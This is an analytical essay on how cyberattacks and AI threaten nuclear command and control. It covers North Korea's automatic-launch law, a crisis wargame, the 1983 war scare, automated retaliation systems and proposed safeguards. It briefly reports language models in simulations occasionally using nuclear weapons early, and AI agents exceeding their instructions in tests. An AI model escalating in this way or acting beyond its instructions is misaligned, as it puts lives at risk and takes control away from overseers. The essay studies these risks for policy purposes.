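A country that fears losing its command links can arrange in advance for its weapons to fire without them. North Korea's parliament unanimously passed a law to that effect on September 8, 2022, according to IFANS's *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*. KCNA's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022), the state news agency's announcement, presents the country's nuclear forces as a means of preventing war. The law gives Kim alone the decision to use nuclear weapons, but if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system,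 a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided beforehand.

The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the clause in North Korea's law as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the country's leaders. American and South Korean forces have simulated such a strike in exercises. Ankit Panda, an analyst of North Korea's nuclear forces, says in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that the wording may mean a senior official would have authority to order a strike if Kim were killed. Other analysts warned in Inquirer's *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* that a catastrophic miscalculation would become more likely if Kim handed launch authority to lower commanders during a crisis.

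The clause applies if the command system is in danger, even if it hasn't been destroyed. A cyberattack on the links to North Korea's missiles could meet that condition. An operation intended to prevent a launch might trigger the order to launch, and any missiles it had missed could still be fired. Commanders with the authority to launch might also mistake a power cut or a faulty switch for the start of an attack.

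APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* concludes that the 2022 law greatly increases the risk of nuclear use by accident or miscalculation compared with the 2013 law it replaced. In *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, the analyst Ellen Kim also worries about automation at lower levels of authority, but notes that publishing the conditions for a preemptive strike makes North Korea's intentions a little clearer.

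The law may overstate how automatic North Korea's response would be, since a government that wants to deter an attack on its leader has a strong incentive to make retaliation sound automatic. It is not publicly known whether "automatically" refers to a machine, a standing order or nothing that exists in practice. Kim guards his power carefully and may be reluctant to let anyone else fire a nuclear weapon. American hacking also may not have prompted the law, which came more than five years after the Times story. The threat of conventional strikes on the leadership would be enough to explain it.

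The law is still the best evidence for the critics, because it describes in writing the response they predicted. Left-of-launch attacks make people safer only if the benefit of disabling missiles outweighs the added risk from a frightened opponent delegating launch authority to subordinates. That risk persists even in years when nobody is planning an attack.

### Faster discovery and wider fear

By speeding up the search for flaws, AI could give more states the kind of secret advantage B has in the example. Finding a flaw is easier than testing an attack on a real arsenal, so the number of possible exploits may grow faster than knowledge of whether they would work. This is worrying because players in Schneider's wargames became more confident when they held a cyber weapon.

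The victim's beliefs also change. Suppose A suspects that B might have an exploit but can't tell. A can offer 30, which B will accept only if it has no exploit, or 60, which B will accept either way. If A offers 30, it keeps 70 if B accepts, but if B refuses, they go to war and A gets nothing. If A offers 60, it always keeps 40. A therefore does better on average by offering 30 as long as it thinks the chance of an exploit is below about 43%.

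Up to that point, every increase in the actual number of exploits makes war more likely, because A keeps making offers that a stronger B will reject. Above it, A concedes 60 every time and there is no war, but a B with no exploit gets the same 60 as a B that has one, so B can gain by bluffing. In this simple model, AI is most dangerous while exploits are spreading and potential victims haven't yet noticed.

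Instead of making a bigger concession, real governments can put forces on alert or pass launch authority down, as North Korea's law provides, even in response to an exploit that doesn't exist. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that because these operations are possible and secret, every nuclear power must consider that someone may have compromised its forces. They add that such doubts can make a state more cautious. News of AI's success in the December 2026 hacking test will strengthen those doubts.

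The Soviet Union offers a precedent for fear that grew with little evidence to support it. From 1981 the KGB ran Project RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a catalog of 292 indicators, some of which concerned the White House parking lot. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB defector, recalled that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, and that headquarters, alarmed by the reports, asked for more. Soviet leaders' fears were genuine. Hindsight shows that they were exaggerated, but they had some basis if Canopy Wing was real.

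A modern state might use AI to search its own missile network for signs of intruders, and such software could repeat the problem. A tool that flags anything unusual will flag something in almost any large network, and officials who expect sabotage will want to see every alert. The United States would have trouble calming fears of sabotage even if it had no exploit. It could let inspectors count its missiles, but it could not prove to them that it had never found a flaw in another country's missiles.

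## Whether a threatened command system makes leaders launch early

A government that suspects someone has tampered with its missiles might decide to fire them while they still work. Much of the worry about hacking and nuclear weapons rests on this "use it or lose it" argument. Ashton Carter, who later became US defense secretary, warned in 1987 that the superpowers could fear for their command systems enough to seriously consider striking first. In 2021 a Carnegie Endowment paper made a similar case about cyberattacks. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) quoted both warnings and tested the argument in a wargame. They found little sign that fear of losing control of nuclear weapons led players to use them, although hacking made the crisis more dangerous in other ways.

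### What the argument assumes

A leader has a reason to strike first only by holding four beliefs at the same time:

1. The command system works now but may soon fail.
2. A nuclear attack is coming.
3. Striking first would reduce the harm.
4. There is no safer option.

The belief that the command system works now but will soon fail makes more sense when the threat is a missile than when it is a hacker. A command bunker targeted by a missile is intact until impact, so orders sent before then should get through. A hacker may already have cut the link, so a leader who has just learned of an intrusion can't be sure that a launch order would work. If half the missiles stayed in their silos, a first strike would still bring retaliation.

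Even with a weak command system, leaders would probably rate the chance of a nuclear attack as high only during a war or a very severe crisis. They may infer from an intrusion that an attack is coming, for the reasons Acton gives, but in peacetime spying is the more likely explanation.

Striking first would reduce the harm only if it destroyed enough of the enemy's weapons. A strike against a country with missile submarines at sea would probably miss enough of the submarines to leave the attacker facing terrible retaliation. The phrase "use it or lose it" is misleading here because it suggests that the worst outcome is losing weapons without firing them. Nuclear weapons protect their owner mainly by deterring an attack, and firing them gives up that protection.

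A large nuclear power usually has safer options than launching early. Its bombers can take off, its submarines can leave port, and its commanders can move to airborne command posts. Its leaders can also contact the enemy or give subordinates authority to retaliate. A country with a few missiles and one command center has fewer options, so the argument that a threatened command system makes leaders launch early is stronger in its case.

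### How likely an attack must seem

A simple model shows how a vulnerable command system could change the decision. Suppose a leader must either strike first or wait. Striking first leads to a loss of F, mostly from retaliation, whether or not the enemy was about to attack. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes and A if one does. If the leader puts the chance of an attack at p, the expected loss from waiting is p × A, and striking first is better only if

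p > F / A

| Situation | F | A | Strike first only if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command system is reliable | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| A vulnerability weakens retaliation | 60 | 90 | 67% |
| The vulnerability also makes a first strike less reliable | 70 | 90 | 78% |
| A first strike would do no good | 80 | 80 | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a vulnerability in the command system can make a leader either more or less willing to launch early. If it weakens retaliation, it raises the loss from being attacked, because the victim can't destroy the attacker's remaining weapons. The leader then needs to be only 67% certain of an attack before launching, down from 75%. But if the same weakness could disrupt the leader's own first strike, the loss from striking first (F) rises too. At an F of 67.5 the required certainty returns to 75%, and at 70 it is higher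 than 75%.

Which effect is larger depends on when the leader thinks the sabotage would start. If the enemy is saving it for the opening minutes of an attack, a first strike launched before then should work normally, and the pressure to launch early grows. If the sabotage may already have begun, the leader has reason to distrust both launching early and waiting.

These shifts matter only when a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack is already close to the threshold. In the earlier example of two independent warning reports, the chance of an attack was 71%, which would justify a first strike at a threshold of 67%, but not at 75% or 78%. If there was a 1% chance that someone had forged both reports, the chance of an attack was 9%, far below all three thresholds.

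The model can also include moral and political reluctance. If a leader counts being the first to use nuclear weapons as an additional loss of 15, F rises from 60 to 75, and with an A of 90 the threshold becomes 83%. However, the model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, although one side's preparations might raise the other's fears. It also assumes that a leader compares the options even when frightened.

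### A wargame with 115 teams

Schneider and colleagues ran their game with 580 players in 115 teams. They held sessions online, at universities, at the US Naval War College and Sandia National Laboratories, and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, 16% called themselves nuclear experts, and one was a former head of state. According to the Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Wargame Series*, more than 600 people have played since 2018, and anyone can download the scripts and handouts to run the game.

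Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country called Our State. Its rival, Other State, was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed territory, declared the territory its own and said it would defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State had invaded Our State, mobilized its nuclear forces and was considering using them preemptively. The teams wrote a response to each scenario, choosing from 16 types of action, and each player then answered a survey.

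The organizers randomly assigned each team an exploit against the NC3 of its rival, Other State, a vulnerability in its own NC3, both, or neither. The exploit would probably succeed and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The vulnerability gave Other State the same power over the players, who did not know how to fix it. Few real exploits would be this powerful. Schneider and colleagues chose an extreme case so that if it had no effect, they could conclude that weaker exploits would have none either.

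None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though by the use-it-or-lose-it argument they should have been the quickest to do so.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half the exploit-only rate | 92% | 11% |
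| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given one | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | Not given one | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. The share of teams that put their nuclear forces on alert rose from 33% to 81%. Nearly 90% of the teams with an exploit put their forces on alert in the second scenario, while the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

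The link between exploits and nuclear use is unlikely to be chance. Nine percent of 115 teams is about ten, so suppose, conservatively, that nine teams used nuclear weapons and that half of all teams had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the probability that all nine had one would be less than 1 in 500.

The evidence that a vulnerability alone doesn't lead to nuclear use is weaker. If about 29 teams were in that condition, zero cases of nuclear use is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The difference between 21% and 11% also comes from a few teams, so it can't establish that adding a vulnerability made exploit holders more careful.

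The players' own explanations help fill that gap. Among players on teams with only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought the vulnerability had made their side more restrained with nuclear weapons. Several wrote that they had held back because their command system might be compromised or they doubted their weapons would work. No team's written plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. The players apparently reasoned like the leader in the third row of the threshold table, who distrusts the first strike too.

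In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider suggests a psychological explanation. The effects of a cyberattack are hard to picture, and someone has to work out whether an attack or an accident caused them. She thinks this delay creates emotional distance that lets people choose more calmly. She also found that experts and other players responded to crises in broadly similar ways, which makes the mixture of students and officials less of a problem.

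### Why the exploit was the greater danger

Players trusted their exploit but doubted their own defenses, although the organizers had described the exploit and the vulnerability with almost the same words and the same uncertainties. A little over 30% of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario anyway. Some teams with a vulnerability also planned to patch it, even though, according to the instructions, nobody knew where it was.

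The most common reason for using the exploit was to stop Other State from launching a nuclear attack. Many players also considered it less escalatory than bombing because it was covert and they might be able to deny it. But many teams saw it as only the first step. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign in their written plans. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four planned attacks without it.

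In the threshold model, a working exploit reduces the retaliation that a first strike would bring, which lowers the chance of attack at which a leader would strike first. If the exploit cuts F from 60 to 40 while A stays at 80, this threshold falls from 75% to 50%. But if the exploit has only a 50% chance of working, the average F is 50 and the threshold should be about 63%. A leader who thinks the exploit is certain to work would therefore strike at a 55% chance of attack, while a better-informed leader would wait.

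The victim's restraint doesn't make the situation safe, because its vulnerability gives the attacker an opportunity. While the victim hesitates, the attacker may bomb the victim's missile bases, believing it can prevent a nuclear reply. The game couldn't test whether the victim would keep hesitating once the bombs were falling, because nobody played Other State.

The results are limited in several ways. Teams had no opponent, made one plan per scenario and never saw what it led to. They had hours instead of minutes to decide, and nothing real was at stake. The two countries were equally strong, so the game did not test an unequal pairing such as North Korea and the United States. Players also decided in groups. One wrote that teammates had overruled and "impeached" the head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A US president's advisers have no power to overrule or impeach the president.

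The game's main limit as evidence about deepfakes and data manipulation is that the exploit could only block a launch. Nobody saw false missile tracks or heard a forged speech, and the organizers told vulnerable teams plainly what the weakness was and what it would do. The players' caution is therefore evidence about leaders who know that the command system may fail, but it provides little evidence about leaders who trust the system and receive a convincing false report that missiles are on their way.

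### The war scare of 1983

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s had reason to fear for their command system. The United States was about to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and their short flight time could have allowed a strike on the Soviet leadership with very little warning. The KGB had already set up Project RYaN to watch for a surprise attack. In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practiced procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

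*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews US intelligence. Drawing on more than 75 interviews and hundreds of documents, the board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, stopped almost all other flights for about a week, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. The board thought at least some of these forces were preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike.

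Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned on November 5 that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany had gone on heightened alert. An *Editorial Note* in the US government's official history of its foreign relations includes his account. If the Soviet order applied to every regiment in East Germany, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes. Perroots told his commander that there wasn't enough evidence to raise the American alert. In December he received a fuller report, which described Soviet preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

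By contrast, the Cold War historian Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, using archives and interviews from the former Soviet bloc, that Soviet leaders never considered a preemptive strike. Such a strike would have required the involvement of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, but its first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that the exercise never came to his attention. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill, but his security staff recalled no emergency visits to his bedside.

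Soviet bloc officials also had good information. East German officers knew much of the exercise's script in advance, and their best spy at NATO headquarters reported that the alliance was not preparing for war. Soviet officers listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to release weapons. This fits Lindsay's point that spying on a rival's command network can be reassuring. An enemy able to falsify the test signal could have removed that reassurance.

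Most of the disagreement between Miles and the board disappears once the air units and the Politburo are considered separately, because the board's best evidence is about what military units did and Miles's is about what national leaders thought. Air commanders can order a precautionary alert when no national leader is planning a war. The *Editorial Note* is more cautious than either and leaves open whether Soviet military or political leaders believed an attack was coming. But Miles has the better case about a first strike, since he found no document or witness indicating that anyone proposed one to the leadership.

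Sources also disagree about RYaN. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA monograph, Fischer (1997) judges the Soviet fears largely genuine and reports that KGB stations abroad received their first instructions in late 1981. One former KGB officer recalled that information from the program went into the Politburo's daily briefings. Miles replies that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that officials were arguing over which signs to count and whether to trust computers with the analysis. Both accounts can be right if officers were already collecting reports before the system for interpreting them was finished.

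Even people inside the program worried about false warnings. Schaefer and colleagues describe an August 1984 meeting where a senior KGB official told his East German counterpart about "the problem of not getting deceived" by faulty indicators. Both men insisted on staying clear-headed and constantly checking whether a supposed crisis was real.

The scare therefore only weakly supports the use-it-or-lose-it argument. Soviet leaders feared for their command system but apparently did not expect an attack that November, and their forces responded with alerts and more spying. This is only one case, though, and the alerts were also dangerous. If Perroots had recommended a matching American alert, Soviet observers would have seen real preparations as well as the simulated ones.

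Anxious Soviet forces did fire too soon that year, though not with nuclear weapons. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Fischer thinks the local air defense commander made an honest mistake. His forces had been on high alert since US aircraft had flown over Soviet territory that spring. The shootdown showed Soviet leaders the danger of giving a nervous subordinate authority to fire. On November 24, according to Miles, the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down a foreign aircraft if one strayed in again.

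### Giving the decision to someone else

A threatened leader can also let subordinates or machines launch if the leader can't. Schneider and colleagues report that many vulnerable teams chose predelegation or automation, but they give quotations, not a count. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell Other State about it. Another wanted to emphasize "dead hand" orders so that the enemy would expect retaliation even after a successful first strike. A team with only a vulnerability planned to cut off Other State's command network, although it had no exploit to do so. It also planned to announce that each of its own nuclear sites could launch a retaliatory strike if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

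The threshold model can account for this choice if delegation is added as a third option. Suppose a vulnerability has raised A to 90, while F is still 60. Delegation makes retaliation reliable again and brings A back to 80, but if no attack comes, there is a 1% chance that a subordinate launches by mistake, for a loss of 60. With these numbers, delegation is the best choice when the leader puts the chance of an attack between about 6% and 75%. Waiting without delegating is better below that range, and striking first is better above it.

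A leader would reach the 6% threshold for delegating long before the 75% threshold for striking, so a vulnerable command system creates pressure to delegate in many more crises than pressure to strike. A 1% risk of mistaken launch may seem small to a leader in a single crisis, but over 20 such crises the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 18%.

The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain how it worked in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone had switched it on, sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, so a human still made the final decision.

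Perimeter could reduce the pressure to launch early, because leaders who expected retaliation to happen without them had less reason to hurry. Supporters of automation make a similar argument today. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, argue that new weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated system of its own.

The danger of such a system depends heavily on what triggers it. Perimeter required signs of a nuclear explosion as well as a lost connection. The wargame team that authorized retaliation for an attack on NC3 did not require an explosion. An outage like the one in Wyoming in 2010 could have met that team's condition if commanders had mistaken it for sabotage. North Korea's law has the same weakness because it applies when the command system is merely in danger.

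Delegation also helps only against blocked communications. It lets a country retaliate after an intruder has cut off its leader, but it doesn't correct false information and may make that information more dangerous. A commander at an isolated base has fewer sources to compare than a national command center does. A fully automated launcher would have only its sensors, so anyone who could falsify their data could trigger a launch without deceiving a person.

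Automation could also remove the caution that the wargame players showed. Schneider told The Record that in some of her work, language models usually imitated human decisions but occasionally used nuclear weapons early in a conflict. Newer models may do better, but even a small chance of early nuclear use is hard to accept in a system that might have to stay on alert for decades.

### Automation as a way to threaten

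Leaders might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, argued that a state could make such a threat more believable by giving up some control, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Letting a computer launch automatically would be an extreme way of giving up control.

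Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three British survey experiments set in 2030. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The warning has three versions: a vague one, an explicit nuclear threat that Putin would decide whether to carry out, and an explicit nuclear threat in which an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft.

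The first experiment surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023. Respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. Twenty percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the explicit threat that left Putin in control. Respondents also rated the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher when the threat was automated. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

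The third experiment is the most relevant to real decisions, because its participants were 117 members of the British Parliament. On average they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at almost the same level after the automated threat (39.1%) as after the other explicit threat (38.5%). Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with a machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

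Schwartz and Horowitz later summarized the work in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), writing that automation made nuclear threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This summary fits the public samples better than the politicians, who became more willing to back down but did not find the threat more credible. The threatening country may therefore benefit less than the summary implies. Any benefit also depends on the target believing that the system is switched on. In the experiments' scenario, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was.

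The surveys measured how people respond to an automated threat, so they can't show whether a leader would want to build such a system. Most leaders would probably hesitate to give up control of their own nuclear weapons. But a leader who already feared a decapitation strike could want to automate because the machine would protect the ability to retaliate and might make opponents back down. In the Estonian scenario, the machine would also start a nuclear war if a faulty or hacked radar reported a NATO aircraft that wasn't there.

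## Which safeguards answer which danger

A rule against automated launch would stop a hacked radar from triggering a missile launch by itself, but it wouldn't help a president who believed what the radar showed. Other safeguards are just as narrow. A secure hotline can expose a forged message, and AI can help defenders find security flaws, but a government still has to decide how to build its network, how long to wait before launching and what to promise its rivals. The table matches the main proposals to the failures they address.

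| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | Weaknesses the government doesn't know about | Outsiders see very secret systems | Flaws that appear after the review |
| Redundant links | Blocked warnings and orders | Money, and more places to break in | A flaw that all the links share |
| Simpler networks | Hidden flaws and confusing faults | Fewer backups and fewer types of weapon | One flaw could affect everything |
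| Separate nuclear and conventional systems | Conventional attacks that look nuclear | Duplicate satellites and ground stations | Deliberate attacks on the nuclear system |
| More time before launching | False warnings | Missiles and leaders may not survive the wait | Blocked orders after a real attack |
| A pledge not to hack NC3 | Spying that the victim mistakes for an attack | Lost intelligence and lost ways to disable missiles | Cheating, and hackers from other countries |
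| A pledge of human control | A machine that launches by mistake | Very little, for a state with no plan to automate | People who act on false information |

### Inspecting the system

In a fail-safe review, independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear weapons and the systems around them for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams urges every nuclear-armed state to hold new reviews that take account of AI. She argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that testing could validate them and that human judgment was central to decisions. AI may undermine all three assumptions. She adds that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand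 nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand the models, so a review would need both groups.

Williams says AI is already moving into work that supports nuclear decisions, such as intelligence analysis and targeting. Scharre and Depp (*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, 2026) write that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continues, including on cybersecurity for NC3. Both can be true because AI can influence a nuclear decision through an intelligence report before anyone installs it in a command center. A review that covered only the command network would miss errors like the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship's cargo.

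Reviewers could also miss dangers by testing each technology separately. In the scenario with a forged speech, false missile tracks and a dead hotline, an inspector who examined only the radar network might conclude that leaders could always telephone the other side. In *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, Bianco and Paul (2024) propose a framework for assessing the combined effects of six developments, including AI, deepfakes and hacking. They suggest that the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, study which of these combined risks belong in fail-safe reviews.

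Inspections have already led to at least one cheap and useful repair. After the Pentagon found a security flaw that exposed a submarine transmitter in the 1990s, the Navy told crews to confirm unexpected orders through a second source. The investigation into the 2010 missile outage was less satisfying because its report stayed secret and people who knew about it gave conflicting accounts. A government can fix its weaknesses without publishing them, but it can't reassure a rival with repairs it keeps secret.

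Reviews also go out of date. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows about sixfold in a year. Even an annual review would leave a long gap, so a government would need to keep attacking copies of its network between reviews.

### Rebuilding the network

Extra links make it harder to cut off a leader, but they may also make it easier to send the leader something false. Suppose a warning center can receive data over three links, and an intruder has an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each. An intruder who controls a link can block a true warning or plant a false one. How much the extra links help depends on how many must agree before officers accept a warning.

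| Rule for accepting a warning | Chance the intruder can block a true one | Chance the intruder can plant a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One link only | 10% | 10% |
| Three links, any one is enough | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three links, at least two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three links, all must agree | 27% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three links to agree serves both halves of the always/never requirement better than a single link does. The other rules for three links protect one half at the expense of the other. However, if all three links run the same software and a single flaw gives access to all of them, the intruder's chance of success returns to 10% under every rule. Spending on extra links therefore helps most when the links use different equipment from different suppliers.

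Authentication codes protect launch orders better than warning data. They let crews reject a forged order whichever link delivers it, so adding links mainly helps real orders get through. With warning data, the codes can verify which station sent it, but not whether the station's computers had been compromised.

A simpler network has fewer programs that could contain flaws, and technicians are more likely to understand a fault in it. Bianco and Paul cite John Gower, a retired British rear admiral, who argues that Britain avoids some of the complexity of other command systems because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. But a flaw common to those submarines could threaten the whole deterrent. A state with silos, bombers and submarines has more equipment to defend but is less likely to lose everything to one flaw.

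Separating nuclear from conventional systems deals with the danger Acton describes, that a conventional attack on a shared satellite also weakens nuclear warning. It would require at least some duplicate satellites and ground stations. Commanders would also have to resist using the nuclear system for conventional defense, which would be difficult because a satellite that sees the heat of a nuclear missile can also see a conventional missile heading for their troops. An enemy couldn't easily check whether they were withholding that data from their conventional forces.

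In Schneider's analysis, deliberate attack is most tempting when a nuclear network is separate but still depends on a few large hubs. A government that separated its systems without also spreading them out could therefore trade a risk of inadvertent war for a risk of deliberate attack. Separation would also remove whatever protection conventional satellites get from an enemy's fear of nuclear escalation. A government could sensibly start by putting the small warning sensors that Acton proposes on other satellites, then move conventional work off the old hubs later.

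### Waiting before launching

Governments can gain decision time by requiring officials to validate a warning, as Dumbacher suggests, by taking missiles off alert so that preparing them takes hours, or by adopting a policy of never launching before a nuclear weapon has exploded. All three make forgery harder because false data has to pass more checks. Waiting for an explosion is the most effective against false missile tracks, since no explosion would follow them.

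The objection is that delay could invite the attack that everyone fears. Bianco and Paul, who also worry about false alarms, note that in a fast crisis a delayed decision "could mean the difference between deterrence holding or failing". The argument has these premises:

1. An enemy holds back because it expects retaliation.
2. If the victim waits, the attack can destroy its silo missiles, kill its leaders or cut their communications.
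3. An enemy that expects the victim to wait will therefore expect less retaliation.
4. With less to fear, it may decide that a first strike is worth the risk.

On this view, the option to launch promptly is useful even if the president never intends to use it, because the enemy can't be sure he won't.

Waiting may reduce retaliation, but that doesn't necessarily weaken deterrence. A country with 400 warheads in silos and 600 on submarines at sea could retaliate with 1,000 if it launched on warning. If it waited out an attack that destroyed 90% of the silo warheads and none of the submarines, it would still have 640. No sane attacker would accept 640 nuclear explosions but refuse 1,000. The reduction could matter for a country with 50 warheads in silos and none at sea. The same attack would leave it with 5, and its enemy might think that missile defenses could stop those.

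The case for waiting is very strong for a country with many submarines at sea and much weaker for one whose weapons all sit in known places. The second country could hide its missiles or make them mobile, but that costs money and takes years. It may also fear that an enemy will use AI to find the missiles anyway.

Surviving warheads deter only if someone can order their use. In the example, a hacker who blocked the link to the submarines would leave a country that waited out an attack with 40 usable warheads instead of 640. Giving up launch on warning therefore makes airborne command posts and submarine radios more important. It may also increase the pressure to delegate launch authority in advance, since the president might die in the attack. Such authority would be safer if it took effect only after confirmed nuclear explosions than if it took effect when a link failed.

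If both countries took their missiles off alert, they might also hurry to put them back in a crisis, and each could mistake the other's preparations for a coming attack. A policy of waiting avoids this race because the missiles stay ready. A rival can't see such a policy, and a frightened president can abandon it in seconds, but it would still protect the country from its own false alarms, whether or not the rival believed in it. Officers could also rehearse waiting, which would make a president less likely to try it for the first time during a real alarm.

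### A promise not to hack nuclear command

Longer decision time limits the damage from an intrusion. A mutual pledge not to hack NC3 would try to prevent the intrusion. The case for one goes like this:

1. An intrusion into NC3 could push a crisis toward nuclear war, even if the intruder only wanted to spy.
2. Each country has more to lose from intrusions into its own system than it could gain from intrusions into its rival's.
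3. The countries can agree on which systems the pledge covers.
4. Each would catch enough violations to make cheating unattractive.
5. Governments can control their own hackers.

If all of this is true, both countries would be safer with the pledge.

Acton's work supports the premise about escalation well, since a victim often can't tell spying from preparation for an attack. It is more doubtful that the gains would outweigh the losses, especially between unequal rivals. The United States might regard access to North Korea's missile links as a way to save Seoul or Los Angeles, and a broad pledge could conflict with the part of Golden Dome meant to stop missiles before launch. North Korea would gain more from American restraint than it could offer in return. The United States, China and Russia fit the premise better because none of them could count on disabling all of another's weapons.

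Spying can also calm a rival, as it did when Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications in 1983. A pledge could preserve some of this reassurance by banning hacking while allowing countries to listen to radio signals and take satellite photographs. These methods don't leave behind code that could later do damage. But they would reveal less about what the other side's leaders were thinking, so a country that now relies on hacked messages for reassurance might become more nervous.

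It is hard to define which systems a pledge against hacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) should cover, because some are secret and some also serve conventional forces. A full list would show a rival what to attack, but without one, a hacker could enter a ground station unaware of its nuclear role, and the victim might think the violation was deliberate. A pledge covering every shared satellite and cable would also protect much of the equipment an enemy fights with, which few militaries would accept in wartime, while one limited to purely nuclear systems would leave out the shared systems that worry Acton most. Separating nuclear from conventional systems would make a pledge much easier to write.

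Verification is even harder, because no inspector can confirm that a country has deleted every copy of an exploit or removed code it planted years ago. Each country would have to rely mostly on catching intruders in its own network. Suppose it has a 20% chance each year of finding an intruder and identifies the right country half the time. A country that cheats then has a 10% chance of being exposed each year, or about 41% over five years. That might discourage an agency that wants long-term access. But a government that plans to use its access next month has less than a 1% chance of being exposed before then, so the deterrent is weakest when a crisis is near.

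A pledge against intrusion assumes that leaders can control their own side's hacking, and that assumption looks weaker than it used to. A president can order human hackers to stay out of a network, but AI agents have already gone beyond their instructions in tests. A third country could also stage an intrusion to look like a violation. The victim of an intrusion might be angrier with a pledge in place than without one, because it would see a broken promise as well as a breach.

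A modest version avoids some of these problems. Each government could require its head of state to approve any operation against a rival's NC3, which would at least prevent a junior official from starting one without considering the nuclear risk. Governments could also agree to report interference, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar promise about hacking would not require anyone to list secret systems or prove that they had stopped spying. It would give an honest government a recognized way to ask a rival about malware before acting on it, although the rival could still lie.

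### What the human-control pledges cover

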